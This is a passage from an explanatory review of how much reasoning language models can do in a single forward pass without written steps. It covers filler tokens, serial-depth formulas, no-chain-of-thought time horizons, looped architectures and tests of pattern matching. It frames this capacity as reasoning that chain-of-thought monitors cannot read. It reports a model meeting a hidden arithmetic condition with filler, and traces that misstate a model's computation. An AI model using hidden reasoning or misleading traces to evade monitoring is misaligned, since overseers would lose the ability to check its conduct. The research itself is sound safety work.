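*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) used much newer models. It first appeared in February 2026, and a later revision covers OpenAI's Sol 5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at high reasoning effort.

The task is to reconstruct a hidden formula one term at a time. Each term is true when three particular bits out of 12 are all 1. Each row of data switches some of the terms on, and the row's label is 1 if an odd number of those terms are true. The model sees the first g terms and 32 labelled rows in which the next term is always on. It has to work out and cancel the known terms' contribution to each label, then find the three bits that explain what remains. A random guess at these bits is right one time in 220.

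| Known terms (g) | Sol 5.6 | Opus 4.8 | Sol 5.6 with code | Opus 4.8 with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 49 of 50 |

With code, the models wrote and ran a program, so they evidently interpreted the task correctly. Running the program was essential. Two small Qwen3 models gave the correct next term at most 0.4% of the time when they had a working program and its output in view but could not execute code.

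Koplow and colleagues call g the depth of the problem, but it mostly measures the amount of work. About half the known terms are on in any row, so with 32 rows, 15 terms require about 240 separate checks and 127 terms require roughly 2,000. At ten tokens per check, the larger problem takes about 20,000 tokens. The checks don't depend on one another, and a circuit of fixed depth can decide whether an odd number of them came out true. A larger g therefore makes the computation graph wider but need not make it much deeper.

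If a model made errors on 0.17% of its checks, never corrected them, and every error spoiled the answer, its accuracy would be about 66% with 15 known terms and 3% with 127. Opus 4.8's scores are close to this, while Sol 5.6 did better on the shorter problems. Koplow and colleagues don't attribute the collapse to the transformer design, and they expect the depth at which it happens to vary by task. They tested the two leading models at only three sizes, so the drop could begin anywhere between 15 and 127 terms.

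## Tests in which models must answer without writing steps

The models in the puzzle studies could write thousands of tokens before answering, so we can't tell from their scores what a single forward pass can do. To measure that, experimenters ask for only the answer, often type the start of the reply ("Answer:") themselves, and reject any reply that contains reasoning. A one-token answer then has to come from a single pass.

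### Recalling two facts in a row

In 2022, Press and colleagues asked models questions such as who won the Masters golf tournament in the year Justin Bieber was born. To answer, a model has to recall that Bieber was born in 1994 and then recall who won that year. They measured the compositionality gap, which is the share of combined questions a model gets wrong among those where it answers both parts correctly when asked separately. The gap was about 40% for the GPT-3 family and didn't shrink as the models grew. Larger models answered more of the combined questions correctly, but this improvement roughly matched the increase in the number of single facts they knew.

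A correct answer to a two-step question doesn't prove that the model worked out the middle step. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang et al., 2024) looked for that step inside the network. Given "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", the researchers checked whether the model's internal activity pointed to Stevie Wonder, and then whether strengthening that signal made the model use what it knew about his mother. They found good evidence for the first step, identifying the singer, and this evidence grew with model size. Evidence for the second step, using that to find his mother, was moderate on average and did not grow with size. For some kinds of question, though, more than 80% of prompts showed evidence of both steps.

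These tests are hard to interpret because a model may reach the right answer by a shortcut. Its training data may include a web page that states the answer directly. The model may also guess from half the question, since "French" is a likely answer for the native language of a French singer's mother.

Experimenters can use invented facts to test whether a model combines facts itself. Suppose they train a model on documents stating that a made-up woman, Ilse Varn, is married to Tom Keddle, and on other documents stating that Tom Keddle was born in Oslo. No document connects Ilse Varn to Oslo, so a model that can reliably name her husband's birthplace without writing steps must be combining the two facts itself. Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o failed at this after fine-tuning on pairs of invented facts, but they succeeded when one fact was invented and the other came from their original training.

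The mixed case shows that one pass can do two-step recall without a memorised answer. The failure with two invented facts is harder to interpret. Within a pass, the model has to retrieve the first fact in a lower layer than the second so that it can use the first to find the second. Fine-tuning may not store new facts in enough layers for this. If so, the failure is a limit of the training, and it may not apply to facts that appear thousands of times in the ordinary text a model is trained on.

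### Three steps, and where accuracy runs out

A later set of questions went back to real facts but combined them in ways unlikely to appear on any web page. One two-step question is "Which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death?" Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. A three-step question starts with Michael Faraday's age at death, adds it to 1900 to get a year, and asks when the Best Actor winner for a film released that year was born. Faraday died at 75, and Jack Nicholson, who won for a 1975 film, was born in 1937. Gemini 3 Pro answered this question correctly without writing any steps.

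| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |

Always giving the most common answer would score below 5%, so GPT-4 was guessing or close to it on three-step questions. Meaningless extra text in the prompt, discussed below, raised the Gemini and Opus 4 scores. Gemini's scores are also a little less certain, because there is a small chance that the model reasoned out of sight. Google doesn't let users switch off Gemini's reasoning, so the test started the model's reply and marked any reply that came back with reasoning as wrong.

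Gemini's 60% can't be compared directly with GPT-3's gap of about 40% in 2022, because the two tests used different questions. GPT-4, a much stronger model than GPT-3, got only about a tenth of the newer two-step questions right. The best models can now often answer such questions without writing steps, which the models of 2023 almost always failed to do. But progress hasn't been steady, and Opus 4.5 did worse than the older Opus 4.

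On four-step questions every model scored at or near chance, a steeper fall than the earlier scores would suggest. Gemini lost a bit over two-fifths of its accuracy between two-step and three-step questions, and losing the same share again would have left it at about 19%. The model may run out of layers in which to look things up, or the four-step questions may happen to use facts that it recalls less well.

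One experiment with Opus 4.5 helps to separate these explanations. The prompt supplied every fact in lookup tables, so the model needed no knowledge of its own, and repeated the question and the tables. Opus 4.5 then did two and three steps perfectly and four steps more than 75% of the time. It evidently has enough layers for four lookups in a row. Its trouble with remembered facts must lie largely in getting them out of its weights at the right point in the pass. (This is close to the task in Peng and colleagues' proof, which rules it out only for a network with a single layer.)

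In January 2023 the AI researcher Leo Gao predicted that language models would continue to struggle to combine facts without a chain of thought, and opened two questions on the prediction market Manifold to test this. The easier one was whether a model could, by 2026, add the atomic number of uranium (92) to the age at which Euler died (76). Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5 both answered correctly in 128 out of 128 attempts. The harder one was whether a model could name the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube (lead, 82). Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly 80% of the time with meaningless text added to the prompt and 20% of the time without it, while Opus 4.5 never answered correctly.

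A larger set of the same two kinds of question is more informative than those single examples. Opus 4.5 got 86% right when it had to add two remembered numbers, and 7% when it then had to name the element with that atomic number. Gemini fell from 89% to 36%. The two remembered numbers don't depend on each other, so the model can fetch both at once, but it can't look up the element until it has the sum. Adding that one dependent step caused most of the errors, as expected if a forward pass can fit only a limited number of dependent steps, though Gao's prediction was still wrong as stated.

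### Why meaningless text helps

The extra text was a count from 1 to 300, placed after the question. It raised Gemini's score from 46% to 60% on two-step questions and from 18% to 34% on three-step ones. Tokens that carry no information about the problem are called filler tokens. Repeating the question several times works about as well. On a set of fairly easy competition mathematics problems, Opus 4.5 went from 45% to 51% with either method, and the type of filler (a count, rows of dots or lorem ipsum) made little difference.

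Language models' ability to benefit from filler is fairly new. As Baherwani and colleagues recount, a 2024 study by Pfau and colleagues found that filler helped only models trained specifically to use it. In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, showed that recent leading models benefit without such training. Baherwani and colleagues tested 13 models on multiplication, nested arithmetic and counting variables in code, and found that filler produced gains of up to 13 percentage points.

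If the number of layers limits a pass, it isn't obvious why filler should help. When an 80-layer network reads a prompt with 300 filler tokens added, each added token gets its own list of numbers, which goes through all 80 layers and can use information from the question along the way. The network therefore does much more computation, and the last position can collect the results. But all 300 lists go through the layers in parallel. A result from the top layer at the fifth filler token can't reach the bottom layer at the sixth, because the sixth token is fixed in advance. Only a token that the model writes itself can carry a result back to the bottom layer, so with filler the longest chain of dependent operations is still 80 layers.

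Redwood Research gives a formula for this. It counts the longest chain of simple operations that doesn't pass through a readable token, a quantity called opaque serial depth. For a standard transformer this is roughly

layers × (4⌈log₂ w⌉ + ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 17),

where w is the number of values the network keeps for each token, n is the length of the text in tokens, and the half-brackets mean rounding up. The logarithms come from adding up numbers in pairs, then pairs of pairs. With 80 layers, 8,192 values per token and a text of 1,024 tokens, the depth is 6,320. Doubling the length of the text makes it 6,400, an increase of about 1%. Doubling the number of layers doubles it.

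Width may help with a question whose steps must happen in order because several positions attempt the same recall, which makes it more reliable. Another possibility is that the model trades width for depth. While some positions work out how old Tesla was, others could already be retrieving the elements for a range of plausible ages, so that the model only has to select one at the end. Circuits do the same when they try every case in parallel. This trade is only a possible mechanism here, and the computation it requires grows quickly with the number of steps.

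Some of the gain from filler may not come from extra computation. In one multiplication test, Baherwani and colleagues blocked Qwen3-235B's filler positions from attending to anything before them. The gain remained, even though those positions had no access to the question. The content of the filler also mattered. The kinds that hurt this model most when the prompt had no solved examples helped it most when the prompt had five or ten. Filler made of animal names or colours reduced the accuracy of Qwen3.5-397B, one of the best models at multiplying without written steps, to almost zero, because the model abandoned the short answer format and produced long outputs.

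Other results do suggest that models use filler for extra work. Opus 4.5 could use it to meet a second, hidden arithmetic condition on its answer without losing accuracy on the main task, which is the kind of parallel task that more width should allow. For Qwen3-235B, a simple formula fitted to the activity at the filler positions predicted the right answer better with helpful filler than with none. Attempts to strengthen the effect in that model through reinforcement learning or training on examples produced no benefit that lasted into testing.

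Qwen3.5-397B multiplies four-digit numbers almost perfectly in a single short answer, but it scored close to zero on nested arithmetic, with five to seven operations one inside another, whatever kind of filler was used. A shortage of depth would produce that result. However, filler doesn't always fail on such tasks, since Claude models do gain from it on very similar arithmetic.

### Tasks measured in human minutes

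Step counts are hard to compare across subjects. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (June 2026), by Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues, uses human working time instead. The team ran 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, knowledge and other areas, and used prompts and format restrictions to keep the models from reasoning before they answered.

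For each question they needed the time an average person would take with a calculator, pencil and paper. Some benchmarks came with measured times, the team ran small trials for others, and Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the rest from examples. They then fitted a curve to each model's results,

probability of success = σ(a − b log t),

where t is the human time, a and b are fitted numbers, and σ again converts the result into a probability. The probability is one half when log t = a/b. That value of t is the model's time horizon.

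GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes. Since 2019, the horizon of the leading models has doubled about every 373 days, which would put GPT-2 at roughly two seconds. If the trend continues, the horizon will reach about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030.

The doubling time is highly uncertain. Ward and colleagues recalculated the trend 10,000 times on random resamples of the benchmarks, questions and runs, and got a 95% interval of 167 to 691 days. Starting from three minutes in June 2026, the horizon in 2030 would be about ten minutes at the slow end and around ten hours at the fast end. But the central estimate changed little when they dropped any single model or used only the questions with measured human times. Separate subjects gave doubling times between 246 and 387 days.

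The researchers also measured difficulty in tokens as a check. The reasoning model o3-mini tried each question eight times, and they took the number of tokens in its shortest successful chain of thought as the question's length. Without writing steps, GPT-5.5 had a 50% success rate on questions that took o3-mini about 1,500 tokens. The question length at which models reach that rate has doubled every 437 days.

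Neither scale measures reasoning depth. A question that takes a person three minutes may consist of many small parts that the person has to do one after another but a network can do at the same time. Some of the benchmarks test recall, so a model may produce the answer from memory. GPT-5.5 could hardly have skipped the 1,500 tokens if every one of them had been a dependent step that needed its own pass. Much of a chain of thought restates, checks or spells out work that a larger network can do in parallel. The trend is good evidence that models can do more in a pass than they used to, but weak evidence about how many steps in a row they can do.

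Models allowed to write their reasoning improved faster. On software tasks, their horizon doubled about twice as often. Ward and colleagues say the rates diverged after GPT-4 because most of the gains since then have come from written reasoning.

In December 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute published a much higher figure in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written working that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, against at most 6 for earlier models. Astra's 40 minutes and GPT-5.5's three are not directly comparable, because the first scale uses competition problems and talented students, and the second uses a mixture of subjects and average people. The jump from 6 minutes to 40 on the mathematics scale is still striking. It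 is about 2.7 doublings, which would be nearly three years of progress at the pace that Ward and colleagues measured.

### Looped layers in commercial models

Filler makes a pass wider, but developers can also make it deeper, either by adding layers or by looping the existing ones, which is also called "recurrent depth". Raschka, who writes about model architectures, explains looping with Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open-weight model from July 2026. After the text has gone through the model's 22 layers, the resulting lists of numbers go through the same layers again before the model picks a token. This has the effect of a 44-layer network and requires as much computation as one, but the model stores only 22 layers' worth of weights.

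A looped model passes a list of numbers from one round to the next. The list holds far more information than a single token, but nobody can read it as they could a chain of thought. If the number of rounds is fixed, the model is still subject to the TC0 theorem.

Published looped models usually repeat their layers only a few times. Nanbeige's developers found that a third round brought too little improvement to justify the extra computation, and ByteDance's Ouro runs 48 layers four times. The research model Huginn is the exception. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* reports that it was trained with up to 32 rounds and then run with 64.

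On September 1, 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra uses recurrent depth. TechCrunch, as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), described the use as limited. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the computation graph depth of the company's current leading models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

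That statement is the firmest public evidence, and it doesn't mention loops. Raschka thought it highly likely that Astra has them, but noted in September that OpenAI had not confirmed it and that Pachocki's words would also fit a model with twice as many ordinary layers. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...*, came closer to confirming it, reporting that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited how far it used the looped design. Outsiders have only guessed at the number of rounds, suggesting figures such as three or four. Greenblatt also raised the possibility that OpenAI could easily increase the number of rounds later. Pachocki's figure doesn't settle whether it could, because it covers only the models as they stood.

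Doubling a model's depth allows about twice as many steps on a problem with no parallel shortcut, but the gain can be far larger when a shortcut exists. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction for the cup game, 32 layers are enough for 64 swaps, and 64 layers are enough for 16,384.

*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* reports a rough measurement for mixed tasks. Experiments on open-weight models suggested that models with 1.3 times as many layers have twice the time horizon without written steps. At that rate, doubling the layers would lengthen the horizon about sixfold, which is similar to Astra's jump in mathematics. The match may well be a coincidence. The experiments didn't isolate the effect of layers from other differences between the models, and a second pass through the same weights probably adds less than a set of new layers would.

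A single pass can also improve without added depth. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) found that reasoning without a chain of thought improves with some changes of architecture and with lower perplexity in the base model. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token of ordinary text. A value of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Better training on text lowers perplexity without adding layers. A model that has learned facts more firmly can presumably retrieve them earlier in the pass, which would leave more layers for the reasoning that depends on them. Astra's mathematics score could therefore be due to loops, better pretraining or both, and the public evidence doesn't show which.

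## Tests of whether success depends on familiar problems

Many of the researchers who predicted a ceiling attributed it to language models matching patterns from their training text instead of carrying out procedures. Dziri and colleagues argued this from the familiar fragments in GPT-3's multiplication. If they are right, longer chains of thought and deeper networks shouldn't help much once a problem looks different enough from the training data.

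"Pattern matching" covers at least three separate claims, and a model could fit one without fitting the others.

| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Familiarity raises accuracy | Equal scores on common and rare versions of a task that is hard enough for the model to make mistakes |
| Unfamiliar problems fail altogether | Regular success on problems unlike the training data |
| The model follows no procedure | Answers that stay right when names, numbers and sizes change, and that depend on the steps the procedure requires |

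### Common and rare versions of the same task

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned in *Embers of Autoregression* that a network that learns to predict the next word of internet text gets more practice at common tasks than at rare ones, so it should do better on the common ones even when the rare ones are no harder. They tested this prediction on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

One task was to decode a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are the most common in internet text. GPT-4, which was told the shift and given an example, decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. It scored below 3% on all 22 of the less common shifts. Other tasks showed similar gaps:

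| Task | Common version | GPT-4 | Rare version | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form an acronym | From first letters | 76% | From second letters | 3% |
| Apply a formula | 9/5 x + 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 33% | 7/5 x + 31 | 0% |
| Encode a sentence | Pig Latin | 39% | An invented variant with a different ending | 13% |

The likelihood of the answer mattered too. GPT-4 reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was an ordinary sentence and 53% when it was an improbable one. McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule, by which the probability of an output given the input is proportional to

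P(input | output) × P(output).

Only one sentence fits a given cipher text, so the first factor should be enough to identify it. But a model estimates that factor imperfectly, so several candidates remain, and the second factor then favours the most ordinary one.

A person who can undo shifts of 1 and 3 can also undo a shift of 2, so GPT-4 can't have been applying a general method for shift ciphers in this test. McCoy and colleagues argued only that some tasks are harder than others for language models, and explicitly did not claim that the hard ones are impossible. They could make that comparison with plain prompts, although they expected step-by-step prompts to raise the scores.

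In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview. The acronym gap almost vanished, as the model scored 100% on first letters and 99.9% on second letters. It also scored about the same on the common and rare versions of the other tasks. Near-perfect scores can hide a difference, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When all the words in a list began with the letter i, o1-preview was better at sorting them into alphabetical order than into reverse order. It decoded a shift of 12 about as well as the more common shift of 13 when the hidden sentence was likely, but did worse on the shift of 12 when the sentence was less likely. Its accuracy on ciphers ranged from 92% for the most likely sentences to 47% for the least likely.

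Familiarity still raised accuracy in o1-preview, the first widely used reasoning model, but the model no longer failed almost completely on rare versions of tasks. It used far more tokens on the rare cipher and the rare acronyms than on the common ones, even where its accuracy was the same.

o1-preview's higher accuracy on likely sentences is weak evidence that it had no procedure. A person decoding by hand would probably also do better on them, because a mistake is easy to notice and fix in an ordinary sentence but may not stand out in a string of shuffled words.

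### School problems with new numbers and irrelevant remarks

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, most of them at Apple, looked for the same dependence in mathematics in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). They turned 100 word problems from GSM8K, a popular set of school math questions, into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. They also made versions with extra clauses that add steps to the solution, and others with an irrelevant remark. All the models wrote out their steps.

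| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.0% | 88.3% | 63.4% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that language models cannot reason logically and instead try to reproduce reasoning steps from their training data. The three changes support this hypothesis to very different degrees.

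New names and numbers made little difference to the stronger models. An accuracy of 90% on 100 questions has a standard error of three percentage points, so many of the drops could be due to chance. In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts), Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov argued for a test that treats the originals and the variants as two separate samples. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede in an appendix that their drops are not significant under that assumption. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) reanalysed 20 models and found a significant effect in eight. In several of these, larger numbers in the new versions explained some or all of the decline. Only two of the 20 seemed to rely purely on learned patterns.

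The extra clauses bear most directly on reasoning depth. Because the number of steps grows only linearly, Mirzadeh and colleagues took the accelerating decline as a sign that models weren't reasoning formally. But o1-preview's performance didn't decline. The researchers also fine-tuned Phi-3.5 on 10,000 problems with one extra clause, which helped slightly on such problems and hurt on those with two. They concluded that more training data wouldn't improve reasoning, which is a lot to infer from one small model and one training method.

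Adding irrelevant remarks to problems lowered accuracy the most. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, when five of them are smaller than average. The total is 190, but o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. School problems seldom include irrelevant numbers, so using every number usually works. Here that familiar pattern led the model to choose the wrong calculation, which it then carried out correctly. The error is a real failure of pattern matching, but it is weak evidence of how many steps a model can carry out. A few of the remarks might also mislead people. For example, one problem asks how much more some loaves cost than some muffins "if we plan to donate" a few of each.

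Apple did not release these distractor questions, according to *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, so tests of newer models have to use new ones. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026), which starts from the same 100 problems, GPT-4o-mini was the only model whose accuracy collapsed when the text contained distracting material. *MathRobust-LV* (2025) similarly reports that smaller models' accuracy dropped 9% to 11% on reworded high-school problems, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed comparatively stable.

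The effect returns when the problems are hard enough. On questions from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 51.5% on the original wording and 4.7 points lower after experimenters changed only the variable names. Solving a problem shouldn't require its original variable names, so the drop suggests that o3 depends on them to some extent. It can't depend on them entirely, because it still solved most of the same problems after the change.

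### Small models outside their training data

Nobody outside the companies that train frontier models knows exactly what those models have seen in training. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, avoided this problem by training their own transformers, ranging from 62,000 to 3 billion parameters, from scratch. The models learned two operations on strings of letters. One shifts every letter 13 places along the alphabet (APPLE becomes NCCYR), and the other moves the first letter to the end (APPLE becomes PPLEA). Each problem applied two operations in a row, and the model wrote the result of each.

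The models' full working was correct every time on pairs of operations from the training data. When the training data contained three of the four possible pairs and the test used the fourth, the full working was correct 0.01% of the time. The models got the first result right and the second wrong, apparently because they applied a second operation that had followed the first in training.

Another group of models was trained on the two operations in only one order. When asked to apply them in the reverse order, these models always wrote the wrong intermediate result but always gave the right final answer, because the order doesn't affect it. They were clearly not following the procedure in the question. Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, and tended to add or drop letters to produce four-letter strings.

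A 0.015% share of new data, which would be about 70 of all possible four-letter strings, was enough for the models to generalise quickly to new pairs. Their earlier failure on new pairs was therefore a limit of training, and one that was easily fixed.

Zhao and colleagues also offer a theorem as the foundation for their view. If Δ measures how much the test problems differ from the training problems, on a scale from 0 to 1, and B is the largest possible error, then

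test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + a term that shrinks with more training data.

This is a ceiling on the error, so it guarantees good results when Δ is small but doesn't imply bad results when Δ is large. Once Δ reaches one half, the right-hand side is at least B, which the error can't exceed anyway. A test on strings of a new length has a Δ of 1, so the theorem doesn't predict whether the model will fail.

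*How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) distinguishes the effect of unfamiliarity from that of depth. Bhatia trained a small GPT from scratch on a million solutions of the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a grid to put them in order. The model solved 99.9% of 3,000 new random boards, one of them in 88 moves. But it failed on a board one move from the solution, giving its wrong moves over 97% probability. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of being solved, so the training set probably contained none.

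On 2,996 of the 3,000 random boards, the network also made exactly the same moves as the algorithm that had produced its training data. There are more than ten trillion possible boards, so it can't have memorised them. It was, in any useful sense, following a procedure that worked only on well-scrambled boards. A model that fails on unfamiliar problems may therefore still follow a procedure on familiar ones.

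Experiments on small models like these can show that a transformer with perfect scores on familiar problems may lack the general method, and that its written steps may have little to do with its answer. They can't show how often either happens in a frontier model, whose training includes far more kinds of problem and usually rewards correct answers as well as imitation. Zhao and colleagues found similar trends in two larger models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, but they first fine-tuned both on the same narrow data, which could itself have taught the models that every answer has four letters. In a rough comparison using shift ciphers, the reasoning model o1-preview handled a rare shift as well as the common one when the hidden sentence was likely, without any special training by the experimenters.

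It is also hard to tell which problems fall outside a frontier model's training distribution. If any success can count as proof that the training data contained something similar, no result could refute the claim that success depends on familiar problems. In a fair test, someone must classify the problems as unfamiliar before seeing the scores.

### When written proofs help

Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *Boule or Baguette?*, studied which kinds of problems written steps help models solve. They built a dataset of over 23 million statements in propositional logic, which combines simple statements with words like "and", "or" and "implies". Each statement comes with a proof in Lean showing whether it is true. They fine-tuned some models to write the proof before answering and others to answer "true" or "false" directly. They trained the models on statements with proofs up to the median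 length and tested them on statements with longer proofs.

The depth of a statement is the number of distinct states its proof passes through, including dead ends. The breadth of a family of statements is the number of different statements it contains at a given size. The title compares broad, shallow families to a round loaf and narrow, deep ones to a baguette.

| Family of statements | Shape | Which models usually did better |
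|---|---|---|
| All statements | Broad and shallow | Those that wrote proofs |
| Only "implies" | Broad and shallow | Those that wrote proofs |
| Only "or" in the conclusion | Narrow | Those that answered directly |
| Pigeonhole problems | Narrow and very deep | Those that answered directly |

In these pigeonhole problems, the task is to decide whether a number of pigeons can fit into a smaller number of holes without sharing, when each pigeon may use only certain holes. Direct answers scored up to 50 percentage points higher than answers with written steps, which seems to contradict the idea that deep problems need such steps.

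But this depth is the depth of the supplied proof, and there may be an easier way to reach the answer. The "or" problems only require checking whether one item appears in a list, which a network can do in a single pass. The direct models may have learned such shortcuts in the narrow families, where all the problems are similar.

The models that wrote proofs often failed on deep problems because they never stopped writing. They generally made fewer ordinary mistakes, in both directions, than the models that answered directly. *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), a summary on the website of Harvard's Kempner Institute, gives a different reason, that long traces dilute the information a model needs. That explanation comes from a separate experiment in which one-layer transformers had to tell whether one symbol comes before another in a chain. Doubling the network's width doubled the depth it could learn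 when it answered directly, but increased that depth by a factor of only about 1.4 when it wrote a trace. Tong and colleagues caution that the larger models may fail for other reasons.

The summary also calls the models that write proofs "reasoning models", but they learned by copying fixed proofs. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, lets a model find shorter traces and penalises it for never answering. The pigeonhole result therefore reflects a limit of training by imitation, and we don't know whether it applies to models like o1 or GPT-5.

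### The dispute in 2026

*Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Quanta Magazine, July 2026) reports that researchers agree that reasoning models get results but disagree about how. Kambhampati now describes what the models do as "approximate retrieval", which falls between pattern matching and reasoning but is closer to pattern matching. On this view, a chain of thought works like mumbling to jog one's memory, and its meaning may be incidental.

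Several studies in the article support part of this. In 2025, Kambhampati's group replaced correct traces with wrong or irrelevant ones, and the model's accuracy on a formal reasoning task didn't fall. Even a model trained only on correct traces sometimes wrote an invalid one before a correct solution. Researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, found that 30% to 60% of the thinking steps in leading open models barely affected their answers to math questions.

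These results show that a written trace may not accurately record the computation, but they don't show that the trace is unnecessary. A step that only confirms an earlier result doesn't affect the answer if that result was right, but it would matter if the result was wrong. In the erasure tests by He and colleagues, both small networks and large reasoning models did much worse without their real chains. Whether the trace's content matters seems to depend on whether the task and the model's training leave another way to reach the answer.

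Direct checks find few misleading reasoning traces in normal use. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) looked for cases such as a model switching arguments between two logically equivalent questions, and reports rates from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking to 2.17% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The true rates could be higher, because a model that gave the same false account every time would pass such a check.

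Much of the disagreement is about the size of the pieces a model retrieves. A person doing long multiplication also recalls 7 × 8 = 56 from memory, and nobody takes that as evidence that the person isn't following a procedure. If a model can recall single steps and apply them to whatever it has just written, retrieval doesn't limit its reasoning depth. Retrieval sets a ceiling only if the model needs to recall large pieces, such as whole rows or whole plans. GPT-4's cipher scores suggest that it relies on large pieces. The partial success of reasoning models on base-7 multiplication, and on planning problems with random strings for names, suggests that they use smaller pieces that combine more freely.

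Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that Apple's puzzle results came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. Tal Linzen of New York University and Google, whose laboratory had published results similar to Apple's, said a system should apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls it reasoning. The problem hasn't entirely gone by that standard, since Sol 5.6, a later OpenAI model, still failed nearly all of Koplow and colleagues' larger formula problems when it couldn't run code, though rare slips may explain much of that.

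## How training changed between 2023 and 2026

The leading models of 2026 still write one token at a time, as GPT-4 did. The main addition to their training is reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

### What imitation leaves out

In 2023, Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3 on correct written multiplication, with no examples of a wrong line followed by a correction. On test problems, the model had to continue from its own lines, some of which were wrong. In the error formula with recovery, this kind of training lowers the error rate but does little to raise the chance of recovering from an error.

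Solutions written by people have a similar gap. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on the reasoning model of that name, notes that these solutions often omit the writer's reflection and checking. A textbook, for example, gives the argument that worked without the failed attempts that came before it. OpenAI had already used reinforcement learning on the models behind ChatGPT, but mainly to make them give answers people preferred.

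### Rewarding correct answers

The Chinese company DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, with no worked solutions to imitate at this stage. It started from a base model, a network that has only learned to continue text. Each training step had four parts:

1. The model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions in subjects such as mathematics and programming, reasoning at length before each answer.
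2. A program scored the answers by comparing the final result with the known solution or by running the model's code on test cases. The model also earned a reward for using the right format, but nobody graded the reasoning.
3. The program compared each score r with the scores of all 16 answers to the same question, using (r − mean) / standard deviation.
4. The training software adjusted the weights to make the tokens in above-average answers more likely and those in below-average answers less likely, with limits on how far the model could move at once.

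Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and the format scores are all equal. Each right answer then gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is right, it gets +3.87, so a rare success has a larger effect. If all 16 are wrong, they all get zero, and the model learns nothing from that question.

A chain of reasoning in which the model makes a mistake and then fixes it earns the same reward as a flawless one, so the model can learn to recover from its own errors without anyone writing examples of recovery.

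R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps, during which it generated about 5.3 million answers. Its answers grew steadily longer. Accuracy and length both jumped at step 8,200, when the developers raised the cap on each answer from 32,768 tokens to 65,536.

The model also used words such as "mistake", "verify" and "check" five to seven times as often as it had at the start. Longer answers contain more of most words, so this doesn't prove that checking took up a larger share of the reasoning. The word "wait" was almost absent early on and became common only after step 8,000, around when the cap changed.

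### Checking and backtracking

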